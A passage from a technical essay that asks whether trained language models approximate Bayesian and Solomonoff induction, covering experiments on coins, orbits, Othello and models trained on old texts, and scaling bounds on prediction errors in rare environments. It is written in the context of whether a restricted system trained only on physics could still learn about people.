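Chess is a favourable case because a game takes little computation and the rules define exactly what counts as winning. A simulation of evolution has to leave out almost everything, and the system would have to guess which simplifications keep the features that matter. Its simulations could reveal that social animals often deceive one another, but not which lies people tend to believe, because that depends partly on accidents of human history that may have left no trace in the training data.

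## Trained networks as approximate Bayesian predictors

During training, an optimiser adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its log loss on a very large collection of text. The model doesn't search through programs, and nobody gives it a list of hypotheses or builds Bayes' rule into it. Researchers connect such models with Solomonoff induction because log loss over many different sources rewards Bayesian prediction.

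### Why log loss leads to Bayes' rule

Suppose that training repeats three steps. A random process picks a source τ with probability ψ(τ), the source produces a sequence x, and the optimiser adjusts the network to reduce its log loss on x. Nobody tells the network which source it is reading. Over the whole of training, the sequence x comes up with probability

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) p(x | τ)

This is a mixture like Solomonoff's, with ψ(τ) in place of 2^(−K). If the network gives x the probability Q(x), its average log loss is

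Σ ξ(x) log₂ [1/Q(x)] = Σ ξ(x) log₂ [1/ξ(x)] + D(ξ‖Q)

The first term on the right is the same for every network. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when Q equals ξ. The mixture is therefore the one predictor with the lowest possible loss. Its probability that the symbol a comes next after x is

ξ(a | x) = Σ ψ(τ | x) p(a | τ, x)

where ψ(τ | x) is the posterior probability of each source. A network that reached the minimum would predict as if it were applying Bayes' rule to everything in its context, the text it has read so far, although its weights no longer changed. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, call this an amortised Bayesian predictor. Inference is amortised when training has already paid for it, so that a fixed network gives the answer directly.

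A network can make the same predictions as Bayes' rule without explicitly using it. Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from one that lands heads 20% of the time. Of 1,000 sequences, about 500 begin with heads, 400 from the first coin and 100 from the second. The next toss is heads in about 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100, or 340 out of 500. A network that matches this frequency gives a second heads a probability of 0.68, as Bayes' rule does.

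The table compares the ideal predictions for this training set with those for a training set in which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

| Tosses so far | Probability of heads, two-coin training | Probability of heads, all-bias training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Heads, heads | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 |
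| A thousand heads | 0.80 | 0.999 |

After a thousand heads in a row, anybody would suspect a double-headed coin. The two-coin predictor gives that possibility no weight because its training included no such coin, so its log loss stays at 0.32 bits per toss.

Feder and Urbanke (2026) ran this experiment with small transformers in *Learning Source Structure*. Transformers are the type of network behind most large language models. They trained one on each set of coins and tested both on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the two-coin network lost 2.293 bits less than the other, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits for the exact Bayesian predictors. There is also some evidence from inside trained networks. Genewein and colleagues describe work by Mikulik and colleagues, who found that a network trained on coin tosses had internal states matching a running count of heads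 and tails.

Amortisation can save a great deal of computation. In another experiment from the same review, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on 530 million chess positions, each with an evaluation from Stockfish, an engine that searches ahead. Without explicit search, the network reached a tournament rating of 2299, against 2711 for Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles outside its training data. A network's speed in use is therefore a poor guide to how much computation its answers reflect. But Stockfish first had to evaluate all those positions, and nobody has a comparable engine that can work out what creatures evolve on a given planet.

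### Training on random programs

If the sources are all possible programs, weighted by length, the mixture ξ is Solomonoff's mixture. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *Learning Universal Predictors* by generating random programs in a language with seven instructions, running them, and training networks to predict the output. Each program was limited to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output.

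The researchers tried five architectures, each in three sizes: plain recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward; LSTMs, a recurrent design with a more durable memory; recurrent networks with an added stack; recurrent networks with an added tape; and transformers. The largest transformer had only six layers. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. For comparison, they also trained networks on data from random context trees, for which context tree weighting is the exact Bayesian predictor, and on data from fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

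| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Context trees | The largest transformer and LSTM matched the exact Bayesian predictor |
| Fifteen algorithmic tasks | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Random programs | Every network had a lower loss than an upper limit on Solomonoff's |

The upper limit in the last row is calculated from the length of the program that produced each sequence, with useless instructions removed. Beating it is an achievement, since the networks never saw the programs. But the limit is loose, because shorter programs might print the same output, and nobody can calculate how much better the ideal predictor would have done.

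Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, which suggests that they had learned some generally useful patterns. Unlike context tree weighting, which works at any length, the trained networks did worse on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length used in training. Transformers failed badly, while LSTMs got worse more gradually.

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that their training data approach Solomonoff's prior as the limits on program length, running time and output grow. A network trained on these data would approach Solomonoff induction if it could represent the mixture and learn it in training. With the limits in place, a short program that runs for a million steps before printing anything has no weight, so the training target is closer to the time-limited prior of Impagliazzo and Levin than to Solomonoff's.

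Most random programs print something dull, so the researchers also prove that nearly any computable way of choosing programs, not just fair coin tosses, gives a universal prior for some language. The conditions are that every finite program has a positive probability and no infinite program does. Choosing programs with a simple statistical model instead of coin tosses produced 137 times as many interesting ones. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) develops a related theory of training on random computations, using programs that finish their output and halt instead of printing an open-ended stream.

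Genewein and colleagues see this theorem as perhaps the best justification for training language models on text, code and mathematics, which they treat as a heavily biased sample of what programs can produce. That goes further than the theorem, which requires a positive probability for every finite program, a condition that human-written data don't meet. Genewein and colleagues accept that human data leave out the output of many programs, and that a gap between real networks and the ideal will always remain.

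### When Bayes predicts a network's mistakes

Matching an exact predictor on familiar data is a fairly easy test. Feder and Urbanke also asked whether the exact predictor could be used to predict how a network would fail. In one experiment, they assigned 64 symbols to the squares of an 8-by-8 grid. The row and column changed independently, each by its own random rule, and both rules were new in every sequence. The assignment of symbols to squares stayed the same, so the network could learn it once and rely on it.

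The next test shuffled which symbol stood for which square. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior cannot learn the new assignment, because its prior gives zero probability to every assignment except the old one. In one version of the test, the calculated permanent excess loss for this predictor was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor's excess loss was 2.299 bits per symbol and the transformer's was 2.309.

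An inducer that allowed for every possible shuffle would have recovered. There are about 2^296 ways to assign 64 symbols to 64 squares, so not knowing the right one adds at most 296 bits to its total loss. The transformer loses that much about every 130 symbols, for as long as the sequence lasts. Solomonoff's inducer would also recover, because a relatively short program can specify each shuffle.

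The architecture also matters. In a harder task with 16 symbols, the assignment was different in every sequence, and the network had to infer it from the symbols. Two-layer transformers ended with an excess loss of 0.134 to 0.143 bits, slightly worse than a predictor that ignored rows and columns. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the exact predictor's 0.038. Feder and Urbanke caution that a matching loss doesn't prove that a network computes a posterior. Their largest network had 26 million parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than a commercial language model.

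### Testing language models against Bayes' rule

Nobody can write down the exact mixture of sources behind internet text, so researchers test language models for properties that any Bayesian predictor must have. One such property applies to sequences whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a single coin. A Bayesian predictor's probability of heads on the next toss must equal the average of the probabilities it would then give heads on the following toss, weighted by how likely it considers each result of the next toss. For example, after heads, heads, tails, the two-coin predictor gives heads a probability of 0.68. This rises to 0.765 if the next toss is heads and falls to 0.5 if it is tails. The weighted average, 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5, is again 0.68.

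This is the martingale property. Falck and colleagues tested it in 2024 on leading language models of the time and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the loss, which no real model reaches. They call the remaining distance the amortisation gap, and attribute it to limited network size, limited data and imperfect optimisation. (How much such gaps can harm predictions is a question that Li and Teng take up.)

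The test is also hard to interpret for a model of human text. People who make up sequences of coin tosses tend to avoid long runs, so the order of tosses in internet text carries some information. An exact Bayesian predictor of internet text could therefore fail a test designed for real coins. The violations show that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors of coins, but they don't show how far the models are from the mixture their training data define.

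Another approach starts from the mathematics of attention, the operation by which a transformer takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) sets out assumptions under which this average is a posterior mean, the average value of an unknown quantity given the evidence. Even under these assumptions, the transformer may still predict poorly. A mean of 0 could reflect certainty that the quantity is 0 or an equal chance of −1 or +1, and these may call for different predictions. The later parts of the network must also use the average correctly.

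### The Young–Witbrock hypothesis

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method. They apply the idea both to a trained model reading its context and to the training process that sets its weights.

One argument for viewing trained neural networks as approximate Bayesian predictors is that neural networks can imitate any Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag showed this for recurrent networks in 1992, and 1,058 neurons are enough to build a universal machine. A second argument draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network already contains small subnetworks that would do well if trained alone. Training might then work somewhat like Solomonoff's inducer, with these subnetworks as the programs and more weight going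 to those that fit the data.

Both arguments concern what a network could contain, but neither shows that a network weights programs by 2^(−length) or that training would find the right ones. Imitating Turing machines also requires unlimited memory, which the usual constructions provide by storing data in the digits of infinitely precise numbers.

Young and Witbrock also give evidence against their hypothesis. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, and worse on tasks that need more. Young and Witbrock also cite the transformers' failure on long sequences in the random-program experiments, though they suggest a different position encoding might have prevented it. As a fallback, they propose that transformers are mixtures of simpler machines, such as finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. This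 fits the evidence better. Transformers can also learn shortcuts for such machines, computing the result of T steps with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of T.

Compression results are the most striking evidence on the other side. Any predictor can serve as a compressor, because a sequence that it predicts with low log loss can be given a short code. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress kinds of data that its training on text had not covered.

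| Compressor | Image patches, % of original size | Speech recordings, % of original size |
|---|---|---|
| PNG, a standard image format | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC, a standard audio format | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Text-trained transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 215.8 | 228.2 |

These figures leave out the size of the model. With Chinchilla's weights included, the compressed version of a gigabyte of data takes up about 140 gigabytes. Still, the large model clearly found regularities in images and sound that it had never trained on, while the small one expanded the files to more than twice their original size.

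*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that such results are a weak test. Any good predictor exploits visible statistical regularities, so success is compatible with Solomonoff induction but doesn't distinguish it from much more limited methods. The objection is sound, because Solomonoff induction would also compress a billion pseudorandom bits to little more than their 256-bit seed, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a language model could do that.

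The evidence supports a weaker claim than Young and Witbrock's. Transformers can closely approximate Bayesian mixtures over limited sets of sources, and large ones find some patterns well outside their training data. No experiment shows a transformer approximating a mixture over all programs.

### Simplicity bias and Sterkenburg's objection

Training might resemble Solomonoff induction in another way, because networks tend to learn simple functions even when complicated ones would fit the training data equally well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, link this simplicity bias to Solomonoff's prior. They gave a network random weights and recorded which function from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no answer it computed. Simple functions were much more common than complicated ones. With five inputs there are about four billion possible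 functions, so the one that always answers "no" would hardly ever appear if all were equally likely. The probability of a function roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ estimates the function's complexity from how far a standard file-compression method can shorten its table of answers.

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory helps to explain this. Solomonoff's predictor is reliable because it dominates every computable predictor, which no computable network can do. Calling the network an approximation adds little, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of programming language and limits. Similarly, every predictor favours whatever is short in some code, so every predictor has some simplicity bias. Sterkenburg finds the result of Mingard and colleagues interesting as a fact about one bias and one compression method, but sees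 no use in treating that bias as a stand-in for a universal one, and considers it more useful to ask which kinds of data the bias suits.

The best reply is to stop claiming universality and make predictions that could turn out wrong. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, do this with a two-part code like the one behind epiplexity. They assume that a network trained on N examples adopts the rule with the smallest value of

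L(rule) + N × D(rule)

where L is the rule's length in bits for that kind of learner and D is its average excess loss per example. As with the 200-bit and 1,000-bit laws in the falling-apple example, the longer rule should take over once there are enough examples to repay its extra length.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea by having networks judge whether a handwritten digit in an image was smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour gave an easy but unreliable hint. A watermark gave a better hint, but a network could use it only if it had memorised a bank of patterns. As the amount of data changed, the features that networks relied on changed as the formula predicted.

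Both this experiment and Feder and Urbanke's could have contradicted the theory, which answers the objection that it is empty. But they don't support the link to Solomonoff induction. The successful predictions relied on a stated set of sources or a particular learner's measure of length. None required a prior over all programs, so the results are consistent with Sterkenburg's position.

### Where a restricted system's prior comes from

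Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable world, including worlds with people in them. A network's prior comes from its training data, architecture and training method. The data determine which sources are in the mixture and how common each one is. The architecture and training method determine which of those sources the network can represent and how it handles data from any other source.

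A restricted system may therefore infer less about humans from traces in its training data than an ideal inducer would. Suppose that every physics exercise in the training library sets gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared. An ideal inducer would treat the number as evidence about the writers' planet, but a network can simply learn to write 9.8. No source in its training uses another value, so a hypothesis about planets would not reduce its loss on that number. In this way, a network can learn to reproduce traits that all the writers share without representing anyone who has them.

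When traits differ between authors, such as using feet and pounds or preferring round numbers, a network can lower its loss by inferring the kind of author from the first few lines. Like the watermarks in the digit experiment, these habits take many bits to learn, so a small library may not contain enough text to make learning them worthwhile, but a larger one may. Adding more physics text could therefore teach the system more about the people who wrote it, though mostly about how they write exercises.

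The Bayesian theory guarantees nothing about data outside the training mixture, as Genewein and colleagues stress, so a network trained only on physics could handle text by or about people much better or much worse than its prior implies. The shuffled chessboard suggests that the network might misread such text indefinitely, because no source in its training resembled it. But Chinchilla, which was trained on text, compressed photographs better than PNG did. A large network trained only on physics might pick up the regularities of human conversation just as readily, and its designer could find out only by testing it.

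## Whether the gap to the ideal narrows with scale

A designer who tests one restricted network learns only about that network. The next version will probably have more parameters, data and computing power, and might come closer to an ideal inducer that can infer the existence of people from a library of physics. Whether it comes closer depends on what causes the gap, because scale reduces some kinds of error far more than others.

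### Parts of the gap

A network may lack data because it has seen too few examples of a pattern, which more data of the same kind would fix. It may also lack data because nothing it has seen bears on a particular fact. For example, even an ideal inducer could not recover the 26 bits about the people who set the exercises from a file of those exercises, so scaling up would not help a network recover them.

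Li and Teng divide up the other errors of a network that trains on m sequences from a mixture of environments. Representation error is the shortfall of the best predictor the network could be with any setting of its weights, so it reflects limited size. Optimisation error is the amount by which training misses the best available fit to the data. Whatever remains comes from having only m sequences. Averaged over environments and possible training sets, the network's total squared error exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most

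η_rep + η_opt + C n e^(−cm)

where η_rep and η_opt are the representation and optimisation errors in bits, n is the length of each sequence, and C and c are constants that depend on the mixture and on n.

The last term shrinks exponentially with more data, but the decay can be very slow because, in the proof, c is proportional to the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If all 20-bit sequences can occur, the rarest has a probability of at most about one in a million, and the proof needs more than 500 billion training sequences to cut the term to a third. Real networks do much better because they apply what they learn from one sequence to others. The theorem shows that the error from limited data eventually disappears, but it gives no useful estimate of how much data that takes.

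Limits on computation at the time of use count as representation error rather than as a separate term, since a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and can't represent answers that take more. Enlarging the network helps a little, and letting it write out intermediate steps or search can help much more. For some problems, neither helps much. With rule 30, for example, doubling the computation would recover only about one more hidden cell. A limited context is also a constraint, since Suwandi shows that discarding earlier text sets a minimum error that no amount of training can lower.

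The ideal in this formula is the mixture that produced the training data. A restricted system with no error relative to that mixture would therefore predict physics texts perfectly, but it would not be a Solomonoff inducer.

### Small on average, large in rare environments

The central theorems in Li and Teng's paper combine all the errors into a single quantity, η, which is the number of bits by which the network's expected log loss on a whole sequence exceeds the ideal mixture's. The network's extra squared error, averaged over environments using their training weights, is at most ln 2 × η, or about 0.69η. If η is 0.01, the bound is about 0.007.

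The proof uses the elementary statistical fact that the mean squared distance from a set of points to any target equals their mean squared distance to their own average plus the squared distance from that average to the target. At each step, the points are the environments' predictions, and their weighted average is the mixture's prediction. Replacing the mixture's prediction with the network's therefore adds exactly the squared distance between the two, and η limits that distance.

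For a single environment of weight w, the limit on the network's total squared error is much looser:

1.1 × [log₂(1/w) + η/w]

The constant is 1.0965 to four decimal places. If w = 2^(−30), or about one in a billion, the logarithm is 30, but η/w is about 10.7 million.

Li and Teng construct a bad predictor to show that errors of this size can occur. Their environment always outputs the same sequence z, which begins with a string y to which the mixture gives a tiny probability q. The predictor copies the mixture everywhere except on the N symbols of z that follow y, where it gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each.

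This change adds very little to the average log loss. A sequence drawn from the mixture reaches any given altered prediction with probability at most q, and the alteration adds at most one bit there, so N alterations add at most qN bits on average. Therefore, η/q predictions can be altered without adding more than η bits. In the chosen environment, however, y always appears, and each altered prediction contributes a squared error of 0.5.

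If an environment has weight q = 2^(−30) and η = 0.01, the predictor guesses blindly 10.7 million times in a row, for a total squared error of about 5.4 million. The exact mixture's total squared error in the same environment is at most about 21. Because the environment is so rare, the predictor's failure adds only 0.005 to its average error, which is within the permitted 0.007. A benchmark sampled from the training mixture would need about a billion sequences to include this environment once.

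For Solomonoff's mixture, the error can be of the order of η × 2^K, so each extra bit of complexity doubles it unless η halves. An η of 0.01 is also optimistic for real networks, because η is a total over the whole sequence. A network that lost a thousandth of a bit per token would have an η of 1 after 1,000 tokens.

### Between the average and the worst case

Another of the theorems covers tests that differ from the training mixture by a limited amount. Suppose that a test gives no environment more than C times its training weight. The network's average error then exceeds that of the ideal predictor for the test by at most

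ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²

If the test uses only one family of environments, with their relative weights unchanged, C is one divided by the family's share of training. The table gives the limits for η = 0.01.

| Family's share of training | C | Limit on extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 0.007 |
| One in a thousand | 1,000 | 28 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 7,600 |
| 2^(−30) | about a billion | 7.5 million |

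The limit depends on the family's total share, even if the family contains billions of members that are each extremely rare. A developer can therefore protect a neglected subject by adding a modest amount of data about it, which Li and Teng give as a reason for targeted sampling and synthetic data.

If the network is trained to minimise the average square of its total surprise instead of the average surprise itself, the square root of η/w replaces η/w in the limit for a single environment, so 10.7 million would become about 3,300. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because η now measures excess squared surprise and the new limit includes a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But the result suggests that developers could reduce errors in rare environments by changing the training objective, without a larger network.

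Changing the programming language behind a universal prior also counts as a shift. If the interpreters between two languages have length c, then C can be as large as 4^c. For the 50,000-bit interpreters in the earlier example, 4^c has about 30,000 digits. The guarantee still formally holds after the change of language, but it is useless in practice.

### Whether people are a rare environment

Li and Teng do not discuss restricted systems, so applying their theorems to knowledge of people is an inference that depends on what counts as an environment.

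Suppose each kind of document is one. A system trained only on physics has no letters or novels in its mixture, so their share of training is zero, C is infinite, and the theorems put no useful limit on its errors. A network that approximated Solomonoff's mixture would give letters and novels some weight. But if specifying their authors took 60 million bits, the lowest of the earlier estimates for a brain, η would have to be smaller than 2^(−60,000,000) for the guarantee to be useful.

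People aren't rare as authors, though, since they wrote every sequence in the library. A network with a small η must therefore predict the visible effects of their habits well. But few or none of the sequences involve situations in which their other traits would make a difference, such as a letter in which one physicist lies to another. As the network grows, it could become nearly perfect at predicting exercises while still predicting lies very poorly.

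It could also be good at both. The theorems limit how bad a predictor can be, and the predictor that guesses blindly after a rare opening was constructed only for a proof. Nothing in that proof suggests that ordinary training would concentrate a network's errors in predictions about people, so the designer of a restricted system can't rely on the worst case for safety.

### When the system chooses its own data

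A system that acts can reach situations that its training data hardly covered. Suwandi measures this with κ, the largest ratio between how often the deployed system reaches a situation and how often that situation appears in the training data. The total error can then grow as κ × η × 2^K. With κ = 1,000, η = 0.01 and K = 30, that is about 10 billion. The error can only get that large over a long run, because the squared error at any one step is at most 2.

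The two kinds of rarity don't always multiply. If every environment has looked the same up to the moment of a prediction, the network's error at that moment is the same in all of them, so the rarity of the true environment doesn't increase that error. The two rarities multiply fully only if earlier observations have revealed the rare environment.

Even η = 0 would leave many predictions unconstrained, because log loss doesn't test predictions about actions that nobody took in the training data. For example, a system trained on physics data would have no record of anyone trying to flatter an operator, so more training on the same records would not by itself correct its expectations about flattery.

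For planning, suppose that total reward lies between 0 and 1. The network's estimate of a plan's value is then wrong by at most

δ + √(ln 2 × cη/2)

where δ is the chance that the plan leads to a situation more than c times as common as it was in training. With c = 10 and η = 0.01, the second term is 0.19. Reducing it to 0.019 requires an η a hundred times smaller, and δ does not shrink at all for a given plan.

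### Orbits with and without gravity

Good predictions also don't establish what a network has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position in solar systems simulated with Newton's laws. The training set had 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens, with each coordinate rounded into one of 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

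Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits very well by fitting ellipses, long before Newton explained them with a force. To find out whether the network was more like Kepler or Newton, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where the m's are the two masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, all nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which ignores distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced Newton's law every time.

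The test was less fair to the network than it looks. The simulations left out the pull of planets on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. Kepler's method was enough to predict it, and discovering forces would not have lowered the log loss. A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network may have lacked information that the comparison model received. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because a network that used Newton's law would still have made the force fall with the square of the distance.

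In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million games of Othello. The next move each network rated most likely was legal at least about 90% of the time. They also trained a network further to output the position of every piece. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept as much of the board as it needed to predict what came next. Similarly, a network trained on physics could learn to output 9.8 for gravitational acceleration without representing a planet.

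In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with gravity to particular design choices. One was dividing positions into bins. A network starts with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, so it has to learn the layout of space from data. The network in the original experiment had learned it only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 between true positions and the best estimate from its internal representation.

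Scaling up improved this map of space surprisingly little. In small experiments, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. With 7,000 bins, extra data helped much less as the training set approached 100 million tokens. Making the representation of each bin 24 times as wide barely helped and sometimes made the map worse, whereas reducing the number of bins to 128 improved it greatly.

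Giving the network exact coordinates avoids the problem, but small errors build up until a simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to the training positions. With the right amount of noise, exact coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

The improved network still fitted ellipses. Under Newton's law, the two most recent positions are enough to determine the next one, so the researchers reduced the network's context from 100 positions to two. They then looked for physical quantities in its internal states.

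| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error in predicted positions | higher | lower |

The network with the clearest representation of force was therefore the worse predictor. A developer who enlarged the context and selected for low loss would have moved towards a Keplerian model. The experiment shows that a difference of 0.1 in R² on force can depend on a design choice unrelated to size. It doesn't show that a network can find an unknown law if its context is shortened, because the researchers already knew that two positions were enough and which quantities to look for.

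### Language models trained on old texts

The closest language-model experiments to a restricted system use models trained only on text from before a certain date. Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model would have far more to work with than three frames of a falling apple, since it would have the physics and mathematics that Einstein had.

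Early attempts have fallen well short. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* gives its size as 3.3 billion parameters and its training data as roughly 22 billion tokens. According to Zhang, Hla gave the model descriptions of experiments such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

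A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off for later ones.

They also tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could write Python programs. Each model got a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than models trained on the web, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct answers were all single lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, a model given the encoding program for a cipher wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is modest evidence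 that scale improves inference beyond the training data, and this is the kind of test that matters for a restricted system.

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie on text from the web, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead on tests of knowledge, and the two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic. The researchers suspect that badly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap. A larger network would not correct these defects in the data.

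Keeping later knowledge out of these models has proved difficult. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and Zhang reports that the 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests leakage, although the check favours events that a modern model can recall.

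Even with a clean training cutoff, a model's knowledge may not end sharply at that date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese that starts to predict historical annals less well before its nominal cutoff. The court chronicles in its training data end in 1820, because officials compiled those of the next reign only in 1856. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to forget what came later does not reliably remove the knowledge, so developers can't rely on such instructions to avoid these problems.

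Leakage makes a success hard to interpret, because the model may have remembered the answer. It is less of a problem when interpreting failures, but the failures so far come from models that are small by the standards of 2026, and scaling them up will be difficult. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A restricted system would reach a similar limit once it had read all the available physics, unless it could generate useful data of its own.

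Some researchers doubt that a larger model would pass the 1911 test. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that Einstein had too few relevant observations for general relativity to emerge by compressing data, so he had to leap to new axioms before deriving their consequences. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences, but calls it "structurally incapable" of the leap, and suggests that models need realistic simulations of the physical world.

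The argument is right about a weakness in treating discovery as compression of a large file, but "structurally incapable" goes beyond the evidence. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, regards this as genuine conceptual progress because the system, though it drew on ideas already in the literature, introduced some small new abstractions. These are a smaller advance than general relativity, but they are hard to reconcile with a structural barrier to forming new concepts.

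### How far growth could go

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues argue that developers could in principle extend log-loss training to the universal limit, and that search and planning at the time of use would then turn the predictor into an agent, as in AIXI. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle if networks are expressive enough and optimisers powerful enough, but say that the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. Those two conditions assume that representation and optimisation errors can keep shrinking.

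The same report also argues for pessimism, because brute-force algorithms that approach AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, which would let a blind search like Levin's find programs about 33 bits longer, or roughly four characters of text.

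Trained networks don't search blindly, and nobody knows in general how fast their η falls with scale. As an invented example, if η halved with every tenfold increase in computation, and computation grew tenfold each year, the worst-case term of 10.7 million would take about 23 years to fall to 1. Each further bit of rarity would add a year, so an environment that takes 60 million bits to specify would need about 60 million years.

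The guarantee would take that long, but a network could learn about people much sooner by finding shortcuts that the worst-case analysis doesn't include. The developer could also change the data. If the environment belonged to a family that made up a thousandth of the training mixture, the limit on the average extra error across that family would be about 28 from the start, with η still at 0.01. By these theorems, adding a little text about people would do more to guarantee that a system understands them than decades of growth while training on physics alone.

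## Upper bound or forecast: what carries over to a real system

A designer who wants a system to stay ignorant of people as it grows can use the ideal inducer as an upper bound, to argue that no system could infer a certain fact from certain data. The designer can also use it as a forecast, to argue that a superintelligent system will infer the fact. If the ideal inducer can't recover a fact, a real system with the same information can't either, but a real system may fail to recover a fact that the ideal inducer can.

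### What the bound covers

In the earlier example, no reasoner could work out from the exercise file the 26 bits about who wrote it that the exercises left undetermined. A system could still be right about those bits if its programmers had built in the assumption that humans wrote the exercises. The bound therefore holds only between reasoners with the same starting information and the same data. Real systems rarely meet that condition, because an ideal inducer starts from all programs, while a network starts from whatever its designers gave it.

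*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the example of a machine that can only print 0s. This machine predicts an endless run of 0s perfectly from the first bit, while Solomonoff's predictor incurs a few bits of prediction loss as it learns the pattern.

Dominance limits how much better a rival predictor can do than the ideal inducer. If a program ℓ bits long can compute the rival's predictions, the ideal inducer assigns any data at least about 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the rival assigns. Its total log loss can therefore exceed the rival's by at most about ℓ bits, however much data there is.

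The ideal inducer's extra loss compared with a rival predictor can be nearly as large as the length of the rival's program in bits. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, and the inducer's probabilities for them add up to at most one, so it gives at least half of them a probability of 2^(−99) or less. On each of those strings, it loses at least 99 bits. Yet for each string, a program only slightly longer than 100 bits can store the whole string and predict it without error.

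The allowance matters most when data are scarce. According to Goldberg and colleagues, for the ideal predictor to be accurate at most positions, the number of observations must be much larger than s/ε², where s is the length in bits of a program for the source and ε is the permitted error. If s is 60 million bits, the lowest of the earlier estimates for a brain, and ε is 0.1, then s/ε² is 6 billion. A predictor with an accurate description of a brain already built in would need none of these observations.

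### The allowance for a trained network

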